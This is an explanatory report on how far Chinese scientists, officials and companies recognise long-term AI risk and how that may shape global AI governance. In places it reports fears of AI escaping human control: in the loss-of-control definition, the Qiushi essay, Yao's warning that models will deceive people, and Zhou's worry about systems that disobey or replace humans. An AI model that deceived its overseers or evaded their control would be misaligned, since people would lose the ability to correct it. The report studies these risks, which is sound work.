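# China and long-term AI risk: the evidence of awareness and the question of influence on global governance

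## What the question asks and who speaks for China

China and the United States are the two main centres of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) development, so international rules against the technology's worst dangers would achieve little without Chinese participation. For years, people outside China who worked on those dangers asked whether anyone there knew about them or cared. Chinese scientists, companies and state bodies have since produced many speeches, signed statements, technical standards and diplomatic proposals on the subject. People now disagree about what these show and how far Chinese views will shape global governance.

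Long-term AI risk is the danger that AI much more capable than today's causes a catastrophe or human extinction, or permanently takes decisions away from humans. The term refers to how large and permanent the harm would be, not when it would happen, and some people who worry about it expect it within a few years. It doesn't cover fake videos, lost jobs or biased software, though these may also be serious.

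Much of the discussion concerns loss of control, for which Chinese official texts have a fairly unambiguous word, *shikong* (失控). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes it as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use it, and people would have to deploy them somewhere with enough access to do harm. Control could also be lost passively, if people relied on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakened. Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A Chinese official who doubts the extinction scenario may therefore know the arguments well and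 agree with the sceptics.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which can write, translate, program and do much else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at most mental tasks.

### What "aware" can mean

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* starts from the common claims that China is intrinsically less concerned about AI risk and that it is now "safety-pilled" (slang for convinced that AI safety matters). There is evidence for both, partly because people mean different things when they say that China is or is not "aware" of the risk.

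In its weakest sense, "awareness" means knowledge, in that someone in China has read the arguments and can restate them. It can also mean voice, when people with standing, such as senior scientists or officials, make the arguments publicly under their own names. A third sense is priority, or how the government ranks the risk against economic growth, political stability or catching up with the United States. The most demanding sense is sacrifice, where a ministry, company or donor gives up money, time or a product launch because of the risk.

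It is easy to find people in China who know about AI risk but have given up nothing to address it. A ChinaTalk writer who had lived in Beijing met plenty of talented people there who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time. Their society still expects them to get a "real" job eventually, and outside an underfunded doctoral track there are only a handful of positions in a country of 1.4 billion. Forbes counts 539 Chinese billionaires with $2.2 trillion between them, yet none has built a counterpart to Coefficient Giving, the American philanthropic funder. Part of the reason is the 2016 Charity Law, which requires charities to register, accept government supervision and work under the leadership of the Communist Party. This discourages the kind of independent organisations that do this work elsewhere. People who have made no sacrifice for AI safety may therefore still believe it matters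 but lack the means to act on that belief.

Inferring belief from costly effort works better than the reverse. Chan (2026) draws a parallel with climate policy in *How China became climate-pilled*. Worry about imported oil and gas could explain China's solar panels and electric cars, but not its enormous effort to move away from coal, which it has in abundance, or to cut emissions from steel and cement. Chan concludes that Chinese policymakers really believe in climate change. This test is harder to apply to AI, because many measures that might reduce long-term risk also serve the state's existing purposes, such as supervising companies.

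The evidence so far suggests that long-term AI risk is at best a middling priority for Chinese policymakers. In *China is scared of AI* (New York Times, 2026), Chan argued that they worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, and psychological dependence than about an existential threat. According to Chan, this is because they think AI is still a long way from rapidly improving itself. Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety group Concordia AI, told CNA in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised".

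### Who speaks, and with what weight

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. In September, after American AI executives called for slower development, the state newspaper China Daily dismissed the call as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and a foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering", as CNA reported. In November a Party journal warned that AI could threaten human survival. Depending on which statement a reader picks, they can report that "China" is worried about AI or that "China" thinks the worry is an American trick.

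The speakers differ in rank, and their texts differ in how binding they are. The table is ordered roughly from most to least authoritative.

| Speaker | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership: Xi, the Politburo, the Central Committee | Xi's 2026 conference speech; the Central Committee's July 2024 decision on reform | Sets the direction for everyone below, usually without detail |
| State Council (the cabinet) and the ministries | The State Council's "AI+" Opinions, on spreading AI through the economy | Turns direction into government policy; a text from one ministry may represent only that ministry |
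| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and generative AI | Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binds companies |
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | Guidance and recommended standards |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry | Reports and tests of AI models | No legal force; a clue to what officials are studying |
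| State-backed laboratories, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, 2025 | A model that developers may copy |
| Companies | Joint safety commitments, December 2024 | Voluntary promises |
| Individual professors | Papers, lectures, open letters | A personal view that may feed into policy |

The Party decides policy and the state carries it out, according to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*, and the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee is the highest decision-making body. The US Congressional Research Service's *Understanding China's Political System* (2012) gives the rule of thumb that a statement by one leader counts for less than a document that a committee has approved. That rule predates Xi's leadership, and he has since concentrated so much power that it fits other leaders better than him. Even so, Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations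 and How They Get Made*, found no sign that Xi was dictating the details of AI regulation. Xi set the general direction, and no agency would contradict his expressed wishes, but think tanks, academics and officials worked out the provisions.

A statement is better evidence of the leadership's views when it comes from someone of higher rank. In September 2021 an expert committee attached to the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms that called for AI to remain always under human control. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) treats the norms as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily reflect the leadership's views. Two years later Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles for international rules, which included almost the same words. Observers could fairly attribute them to the top of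 the Party only after that.

High rank does not guarantee binding force, though, especially on long-term risk. The CAC's Interim Measures oblige providers of many public-facing models to register them and pass a security assessment before release. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the existing rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. TC260's framework does name loss of human control and weapons of mass destruction, but it is non-binding, so counting every mention of long-term risk would overstate how much anyone has to do about it. Given this gap, Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators start requiring companies to evaluate their models for catastrophic risks.

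Party publications need careful reading because they carry the Party's name but are not decisions. 青原 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), wrote in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. The essay adds that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and might even threaten human survival. This passage is one sentence in a long article that also covers power-grid attacks, the gap between rich and poor countries, and unnamed states that treat AI too much as a security matter. Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie Endowment analyst behind the two studies above, called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. jacquesthibs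 adds that some may take it as the journal's own view and not a shift in policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. The essay is good evidence that the Party's ideological press will now print the argument, though a Central Committee decision in the same words would be much more significant.

The weight of statements from lower in the table depends on whether their ideas reach policymakers. Chinese professors sit on government advisory bodies, and Sheehan judges that senior scientists in China often have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers, while business leaders have a weaker one. One person can also hold several of the positions in the table. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired the ministry committee behind the 2021 norms and, two years later, co-signed an academic paper warning of human extinction. The CAC borrows experts from other ministries' think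 tanks when it drafts rules, and CAICT staff have worked closely with it. A professor's warning is therefore poor evidence of what the state thinks today, but somewhat better evidence of what it may consider next. However, few people in these debates will argue against the leadership's known wishes, so outsiders can infer little from their silence on a point.

### Two terms that mislead in translation

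The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", from industrial accidents to political stability. An English translator has to choose between them, and many foreign readers take "AI safety" to mean preventing runaway machines, which is often not what the Chinese text means. A 2025 national standard on generative AI lists 31 *anquan* risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. Alex Colville of the China Media Project examined sample questions that a body involved in drafting the standard had helped to write, and found that they treat Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. The standard is formally a recommendation, but Colville points out that a company cannot legally launch a model without filing it with the CAC and meeting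 the regulator's standards.

Seventeen Chinese companies signed the December 2024 commitments on AI *anquan*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the commitments as a "surprising consensus" with foreign developers on guarding against catastrophe. Colville replied that ten of the signatories had also contributed to the standard, so the pledge probably put political security first. This is a good reason to interpret *anquan* carefully, but the companies may have meant more by it than what regulators test for.

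The opposite mistake is to assume that *anquan* always refers to censorship. The Central Committee's July 2024 decision called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, and Sheehan inferred the word's meaning from the surrounding text. The clause follows food and drug safety and biosecurity in a passage on disasters and public emergencies, and the decision mentions AI-generated content elsewhere. Here *anquan* most likely means safety from large-scale dangers to the public. The meaning of "controllable" also has to be inferred. In the leadership's older formula that AI be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", the context suggested national control over the technology more than human control over a machine.

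The Chinese term for AGI causes a different confusion. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean artificial general intelligence, but GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* notes that translators also render it as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which describes any versatile chatbot. In March 2026, China's new five-year plan mentioned exploring development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. A forum post reported this under the title *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, but readers objected that the term had appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and probably meant general-purpose AI. They also noted that the mention took up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

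If the plan means AGI, the Chinese state has adopted as a goal the technology that long-term risk is about. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues roughly this, drawing on both policy documents and company behaviour. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* recounts that the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence of a top-down Chinese AGI effort and pointed to the ambiguity of the term, but admitted that he had no view into the defence sector. Company heads have been less ambiguous. When Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, the Chinese text used the Latin letters "AGI" and "ASI", which rule out the weaker meaning. Official plans use the Chinese characters, so readers have to judge the meaning from the surrounding sentences.

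Different kinds of evidence suit different senses of Chinese "awareness". Scientists' papers and signatures bear on knowledge and voice, and opinion surveys and media studies bear on how far the ideas have spread. Party and government documents are the best guide to priority. Company practice and the making of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, bear on cost. Any of this awareness would begin to affect other countries through diplomacy, at the United Nations and with Washington.

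## The early debate about Chinese awareness and why it was criticised

By 2015 Chinese readers could find both the argument that AI might one day escape human control and a specialist's reasons for dismissing it. In January of that year Tim Urban, an American blogger, published a long essay on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A Chinese translation appeared in February and spread widely on the messaging service WeChat. Wang (2015) replied that June with *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory"), published in a magazine of the China Computer Federation, a professional body for computer scientists. Wang, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, called the idea of a coming "singularity", when machines overtake people, junk science because its supporters offered no rigorous mathematics, testable measure or repeatable experiment. Wang added that speech recognition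 still made mistakes with children, old people and strong accents, and saw no need to fear for human safety.

Newspapers carried the debate too. On 18 July 2017, two days before the State Council released its national AI plan, the Shanghai daily Wenhui Bao (2017) printed a roundtable on whether AI research needed an ethical "brake", with two humanities scholars on one side and two scientists on the other. The next day it printed a reader's question about a lecture in Beijing that month, in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari had predicted that inorganic beings would gradually bring organic humankind to an end. Yu Hai, one of the humanities scholars, answered that this could only happen if machines became conscious, and that he trusted people not to let their own creation destroy them.

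Few of the people abroad who worried about AI risk could read any of this.

### The claim and the first reply

Observers outside China usually believed that the Chinese were not discussing long-term AI risk. For example, a commenter on a forum popular with effective altruists, whose members fund and staff much of the work on AI risk, was "unaware of a single major group in China that professes to care" about existential risk from AI. The commenter acknowledged that such a group might exist and asked for evidence. This claim was reasonable because it described only what one English-speaking reader knew. The argument became much weaker when people dropped the caveat and concluded that nobody in China cared.

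Another user replied with the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence issued these 15 principles with leading universities and the companies Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Under "long-term planning", the signatories encouraged continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. They also called for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". *Syllabus* (Ding, Fischer and colleagues, 2020), a reading list on AI in China, described the principles as arguably the most significant Chinese document on AI ethics up to then.

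The academy was a major group. ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) recounts that it was founded in November 2018 and given the job of carrying out the city of Beijing's AI plan, and that its first global conference drew 1,500 people. So the reply disproved the commenter's claim, at least if the important word is "professes". But encouraging others to do research is a mild commitment, and it was only part of one principle out of 15. The user who replied also admitted to finding the document by chance, so it was unclear how many other relevant documents had gone unread.

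### What translators found

Jeffrey Ding, then a doctoral student at Oxford and the China lead at its Centre for the Governance of AI, did more than anyone to answer that. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China’s AI Dream*, listed four common beliefs as myths:

- that China's AI planning began with the 2017 State Council plan;
- that its approach was top-down and monolithic;
- that it was winning an AI arms race;
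- that there was "little to no discussion" of AI ethics and safety in the country.

Ding countered the last of these with a book that Tencent's research institute, the government think tank CAICT and others had published in November 2017. One chapter goes through the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers had drawn up at a conference in California earlier that year and which cover the dangers of very advanced AI. In Ding's translation, the Chinese authors called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. Chinese researchers were also helping to translate a long report by the IEEE, the international engineers' association, on ethical design.

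The same report contains the best evidence for the other side. Of more than 150 people at the Asilomar conference, one worked at a Chinese institution, and he had since left. The Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit that organised the conference, had funded 37 researchers to work on AI safety, none of them in China. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed its open letter against autonomous weapons, three worked at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and none at institutions in mainland China. Ding concluded that China engaged little with Western institutions on AI safety but showed "promising signs" of taking the subject seriously at home.

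A few months later, *The Bostrom of China?*, published in Ding's newsletter of translations, presented a long essay by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. (Nick Bostrom is the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book made superintelligence a serious topic in the West.) Zhao's nearer-term worries were self-driving cars, unemployment, people's alienation from one another and AI weapons. But he saw superintelligence as a threat to human existence, and he set out conditions for surviving it. People would need almost unlimited energy, so that they and the machines had no reason to fight over resources. Engineers would need to build in a kind of bomb that would destroy any system that tried to rewrite its own programming. And the world would need a new political order, which Zhao based on the classical Chinese idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven".

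Zhao's thinking was distinct from the Western debate. In the abstract of a journal article, Zhao (2019) argued that AI would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values, because all hostility comes from them. Many Western researchers hoped to make AI safe by teaching it what people value, which is roughly what Zhao feared.

The third find was an essay by Zhou Zhihua, a professor at Nanjing University who leads one of China's top machine learning groups. Zhou argued that researchers should not even touch "strong AI", a term close to AGI. The essay came out in a publication of the China Computer Federation, whose magazine had carried Wang's dismissal in 2015. Zhou held to this position on a later panel, which Weijie Zhao (2022) wrote up for a Chinese science journal in *Inspired, but not mimicking*. Zhou saw no need to create self-conscious systems that "may disobey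 or even take the place of human beings". Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences agreed, but on the grounds that AI that reproduced human intelligence as a whole was neither possible nor necessary.

Ding told EdTechReview that his biggest surprise was how well the Chinese AI community knew Western work, including work on ethics and safety. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (August 2019), he said he had "updated significantly" after reading more, and that nobody had really looked at Zhou's essay until his group found it. Asked whether China would soon have its own version of the Western institutes devoted to existential risk, Ding answered "probably not, at least not yet". He thought there might be more organisations that outsiders hadn't found, and that the Berggruen Institute was looking at related questions. The Berggruen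 Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom*, a Chinese book on AI with 17 contributors, including Zhao, appeared in March 2020 and bore this out, although a book of philosophy did not fill the place of a research institute.

### Four objections to the claim

People who criticised the early debate made several different complaints, which are worth separating because they are not equally good.

Critics complained most often that outsiders who hadn't read Chinese sources assumed those sources didn't discuss long-term AI risk. Ding pointed out that the best Chinese researchers read English, while Western researchers generally can't read Chinese. Ding had never heard of Zhao Tingyang until a friend passed on Zhao's essay, although a professor of political philosophy described Zhao as very influential in China. The critics' complaint is correct, and the 2015 magazine article and the Shanghai roundtable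 support it as well as anything Ding translated.

Translating such texts doesn't show how common they were. A translator looking for essays on superintelligence will find them, but nobody counted the Chinese writing on AI that ignored the subject. Zhou and Zhao might have been typical or very unusual. *China x AI Reference List* (2025), which gathers English-language material on China and AI, still warns readers who don't know Chinese against forming strong views from a few selected sources, and that applies equally to optimists and sceptics.

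Critics also objected that outsiders treated one actor as representative of the whole country. This was the second myth Ding challenged, and his report shows agencies, companies, laboratories and local governments pursuing their own interests. Chinese actors also disagreed about safety. In November 2017 CAICT held a seminar on AI and law that was also the launch of the Tencent book. Shen Weixing, the dean of Tsinghua University's law school, said that AI was an unstoppable trend that people should embrace and not worry about excessively. Li Guobin, who headed a communications law institute in Beijing, wanted scholars to deal with the problems before they arose. Other Chinese AI leaders dismissed regulation and philosophising altogether.

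Those disagreements are as much a problem for anyone who quotes Zhou to show that China is worried as for anyone who says that China is indifferent. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023), by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, found that most of the 1,032 people it surveyed in China thought strong AI should be developed, which puts Zhou in the minority.

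A subtler objection is that outsiders judged Chinese awareness by Western standards. They looked for Chinese names at Asilomar, Chinese signatures on American letters and Chinese institutes modelled on Oxford's. Someone in Beijing could have thought hard about losing control of AI without appearing in any of those counts. Official texts may have expressed the same worry in other words. The 2017 State Council plan has sections on ethics, some of which mention alienation between humans and robots. A 2018 government white paper on AI standards, which Ding helped translate, stressed that the design goals of AI should match the interests and morals of most people. Ding doubted that these were "western topics", since anybody would want a machine to be controllable and reliable.

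The objection has a problem, though. If everybody wants controllable machines, a call for them is poor evidence that the writer was thinking about superintelligence. Ding said only that the 2017 plan could be read as anticipating a conflict between human and machine goals. A reader who stops using Western vocabulary as the test needs another one, or every routine sentence about reliability will count as concern about extinction. Zhao and Zhou are stronger cases, because they discussed machines overpowering or replacing people and rejected the usual Western remedies. Someone who thinks strong AI should never be built has little reason to found an institute to make it safe.

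The most politically significant objection is that the claim gave people a reason to race. If Chinese developers don't care about catastrophe, an American laboratory that slows down for safety only lets a careless rival get there first. Someone who believes this can be very worried about AI and still conclude that their own side should hurry. Ding warned that important people would use China as a "bogeyman" or a "Sputnik" whatever the facts, as Americans had used the Soviet satellite of 1957. One example was a leaked White House memo that justified centralising the 5G network partly by China's lead in AI, without explaining the connection. In *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* (2020), a survey of the field, Ding calls stories of an arms race and global dominance "overblown".

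Ding also explained how thinking in terms of a race can stop both sides from cooperating. Suppose a joint medical project would bring China ten points of benefit and the United States eight. An American government that cares only about its lead over China would refuse, because it would lose two points relative to China. But refusing makes sense only if the two countries are the only players. If other countries are willing to take America's place, China still gets its ten points and the United States misses out on its eight.

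All this is a good reason to check the claim carefully before repeating it, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false, because a belief can suit people who want a race and still be true. Ding's examples mostly concern exaggerated Chinese *capability* and don't show that a belief in Chinese indifference to risk changed any government's policy, though it's easy to see how it could.

### Mistrust or real disagreement

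*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-Cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) turned these complaints into an academic case. Five researchers from Cambridge and Beijing wrote it, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They argued that misunderstanding and mistrust prevent Europe and North America from cooperating with East Asia on AI more often than fundamental differences of principle do. In their summary for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), they observed that talk of a race between AI superpowers tends to go with a belief that the two sides' values are irreconcilable. That belief discourages cooperation, and without cooperation, competitive pressure may lead countries to invest too little in safety.

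They proposed publishing key documents in several languages, setting up exchange programmes for researchers, and developing joint research agendas. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises the paper as saying that cooperation is crucial in areas like military technology, while the need for global standards elsewhere should depend on what different populations want. In Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Ó hÉigeartaigh later cited as a precedent the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists met throughout the Cold War, even when their governments seemed very far from trusting each other.

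The argument fits some cases well. Ding's example was privacy, which in Chinese discussions often means protecting personal data from thieves and companies, and less often from the state. Two delegations could sign the same sentence on privacy and understand it differently. Translation alone doesn't fix this, because subtleties of language can cause misunderstandings even when a document exists in both languages.

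But closer reading can also widen a disagreement, as it did when Colville examined the test questions for the *anquan* standard. Mistrust can also be justified. Sheehan thinks that China and the United States both have good reason to be deeply suspicious of each other's intentions on AI safety. The 2020 paper was also about AI ethics in general, and people who agree on fairness and transparency may still disagree about whether superintelligence is a danger. The paper showed that nobody should assume an unbridgeable difference of values, but it relied on statements of principle, so it could not rule out that such a difference would appear once the principles had to be applied.

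### Texts that exist and texts that matter

The best answer to the critics is that a text proves only that somebody wrote it, a point Ding made himself. He told the Future of Life Institute that principles have no "teeth" unless someone enforces them or funds research, expert diplomacy and technical meetings on the problems they name. He expected Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba to behave much like Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which publish ethical positions and then pursue profit.

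Some evidence from the following years supports the sceptics. Ding and a co-author studied papers from 2020 to 2022 on Chinese large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview from June 2023, Ding reported that the papers for about half of the roughly 20 models included a section on ethics, governance or safety. These sections dealt mostly with bias, fairness and toxic content, not AGI. Ding thought Chinese discussion of AGI and long-term safety was "not as robust and deep" as in Western countries. The study is better evidence than any single essay because it covers what developers chose to write about across a group of models. It isn't decisive, since an engineer may worry about superintelligence but see no reason to mention it in a paper on a chatbot.

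The same doubt applies to official documents. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a study by MERICS, a German think tank on China, describes the 2019 Governance Principles as the most official statement of the Chinese approach to AI ethics at the time. An expert group had drafted these eight principles for the Ministry of Science and Technology. The study's title suggests doubt that such principles could constrain anyone whose incentives conflict with them.

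Still, a text that changes nothing when it appears may matter later. The principles from the ministry's expert committee had no force in 2019, but the committee was still worth watching, because it went on to write the 2021 norms that Xi later echoed. The lack of institutes should also be interpreted with caution, because China restricts charities.

By 2020 the correction had reached effective altruists, the audience that most needed it. *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*, a podcast from the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, opened with the four myths. At that point one could defend only the modest claim that educated people in China knew the arguments, a few prominent ones accepted them, and nobody outside China had good evidence that the government or the companies were acting on them.

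### The opposite mistake

Some outsiders saw no Chinese interest in the dangers of advanced AI, and others saw a national drive to build it. Both groups wrongly treated China as a single actor, when it has many competing institutions.

They usually read this into the State Council's 2017 plan, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made available in English within weeks. The State Council wanted China to match the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Ding recalled in 2023 that many Western observers took the ambition as proof that China already led. They also took it as proof of central control, though local governments and companies had started earlier and the State Council was partly following them. The city of Tianjin, for example, had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan came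 out.

In 2018 Ding tried to measure the gap between China and the United States with an index of hardware, data, research and commercial activity, on which China scored 17 and the United States 33. Ding called the index a first cut, and its figures are now only of historical interest, but they gave little reason to think China was about to overtake the United States. China's advantage in data could have made up the difference on its own only if data mattered more than four times as much as each of the other factors.

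Ding also found little sign of an AGI programme. Seth Baum had counted six AGI projects in China, but Ding thought only Tencent and the chip company Horizon Robotics came close to qualifying, because both named AGI as a goal. Neither was at the level of OpenAI or DeepMind. The main motive behind Chinese AI policy was economic growth. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse of Concordia AI similarly describes a pragmatic approach centred on using AI throughout the economy. Chinese company heads later talked about AGI, but that doesn't justify the earlier reading of the 2017 plan, which rested on very little evidence.

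A year after his 2018 report, Ding found some of the same bias in it. He thought he had paid too much attention to the central government's announcements and too little to what companies and cities were doing.

### From awareness to influence

In August 2024 Sheehan judged that Chinese views on AI safety had shifted. He wrote that for most of the previous five years it had been unclear whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared the fear of extreme risks, but that there was now "mounting evidence" that they did. He traced the first signs to about 2020, among elite scientists and policy advisers. The discussion sped up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Several of the country's best-known scientists began warning publicly of catastrophe and signing statements with foreign colleagues, and government documents followed.

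This chronology suggests that the early sceptics' doubts were more reasonable than some of their critics allowed. If a specialist who reads Chinese found the matter unclear until about 2023, an English-speaking forum user could hardly have been certain. But Chinese thinking about the problem was older, since Zhou and Zhao had written about it before 2020. Sheehan's date marks when concern became visible among scientists with access to government.

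Others were more confident. A few months before Sheehan, the Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) introduced an interview with two members of Concordia AI by stating that AI safety was "much more advanced in China than is generally appreciated" and that international coordination was therefore quite possible. This inference is too quick, because two governments can fear the same accident and still refuse to accept limits if each suspects that the other will cheat. Sheehan treated recognition of a common threat as a prerequisite for cooperation, but he still thought binding agreements unlikely and saw more room for narrow technical exchanges on risks that cross borders. He noted that Chinese policy advisers like to repeat an old Party phrase that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

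People are still collecting evidence of Chinese awareness. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, gathers Chinese statements on extinction risk, including Zeng Yi's warning to the UN Security Council. But another quotation now adds little, because it is already clear that prominent Chinese scientists know and voice the arguments. The useful questions now are which risks the government means to act on and what it will ask of other countries.

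China's influence also matters whether or not its leaders are sincere. In November 2023 China joined the United States, the European Union and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, at a summit in Britain. Sheehan pointed out that the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories and that Chinese officials had long feared exclusion from international rule-making. They might have signed out of real concern, or just to avoid being excluded. Either way, China was now part of the international discussions, and other governments had to deal with what it wanted.

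Some Chinese authors had connected safety with influence from the start. In another chapter of the 2017 Tencent book, they urged China to write guidelines for AI ethics and go "from being a follower to being a leader" in regulating the technology. Ding thought AI might be the first technology for which China successfully set international standards. When the main international standards bodies formed a joint committee on AI, a Huawei director won the contest to chair it, and Beijing won the contest to host its first meeting, planned for April 2018. In 2024 Sheehan was watching for a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, as a sign of how seriously the government took the risks at home. China launched one in February 2025, and by June Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that its primary function was to represent the country in international AI talks.

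## What Chinese scientists have said and signed

A small group has made most of the Chinese statements on long-term risk that foreigners quote. Most are senior computer scientists, and some also help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association. The table gives the positions of eight of them and shows which of them signed the joint statements of the first four International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The signatures come from the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

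| Scientist | Position and access | Dialogue statements signed, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao (姚期智) | Dean at Tsinghua University; the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize | All four |
| Xue Lan (薛澜) | Dean at Tsinghua and policy scholar; chaired the science ministry's committee on AI governance | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Zeng Yi (曾毅) | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; has sat on the national AI governance committee and a UN advisory body on AI | Ditchley, Beijing, Venice |
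| Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) | Professor at Tsinghua; former president of Baidu | Ditchley, Beijing, Shanghai |
| Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) | Professor at Peking University; chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Beijing |
| Zhou Bowen (周伯文) | Director of Shanghai AI Laboratory | None |
| Zhang Bo (张钹) | Dean at Tsinghua; helped set up its AI research group in 1978 | None |
| Zheng Nanning (郑南宁) | Former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University; briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 | None |

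### Fears about machines that people cannot control

Yao's worry comes from his own field, the theory of computation. *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports that he told the Shanghai conference in July 2025 that theorists can often prove what a traditional algorithm will do, but have no such guarantee for AI systems. He added that AGI was arriving faster than expected. A month earlier, according to MIRI's collection of quotations, he had warned that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough, and had called for attention to "existential risks".

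Zeng has spoken about extinction more often than the others, and to more official audiences. *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (Zeng, 2023), published in the state-run newspaper Global Times in June 2023, called on countries to jointly guard AI's safety while sharing its benefits. The following month, Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. He argued that people "haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that finding such reasons might take decades.

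In a long interview printed in January 2026 in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, Zeng said he expects the current way of teaching models human values to fail for superintelligence. Developers have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Zeng also pointed out that models learn from the internet, which contains many examples of people behaving badly. He would prefer AI that develops empathy and altruism of its own. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, who thought human emotions were the most dangerous thing a machine could learn, would presumably disagree.

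Zeng wrote in People's Daily that it would be better to slow down a little than to lead humanity into an irreversible disaster. China Daily published English excerpts in February as *Superintelligence development* (2026), noting that the views weren't necessarily its own. Publication in People's Daily shows that a scientist can make this argument to the Party's own readers. But Zeng also praised China's Global AI Governance Initiative and put the main duty of restraint on countries with advanced technology, so the editors could publish the piece without contradicting policy.

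Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin have been less specific about how machines might escape control. In 2023 Zhang compared AI with nuclear technology and said that, given the choice, it might have been best never to discover uranium and radium. Xue concentrates on institutions. In April 2026, on a panel with Zeng and the American senator Bernie Sanders, he complained that the many existing agreements on AI were "fragmented" and less effective than they should be. Zeng said on the same panel that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe.

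Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes an earlier essay by Huang, from 2015, the year Wang dismissed the singularity as junk science. Huang argued that nothing fundamental prevented engineers from building a "superbrain" by copying or simulating the human brain. He said such a machine could run without rest, cooperate with others on any scale and improve itself. He thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them.

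Huang mostly looked forward to this. He hoped a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people and would carry them beyond their physical limits, though he admitted he couldn't tell whether angels or devils would arrive. The essay is therefore good evidence that a leading Chinese scientist knew the arguments early, but it does little to show that he was afraid.

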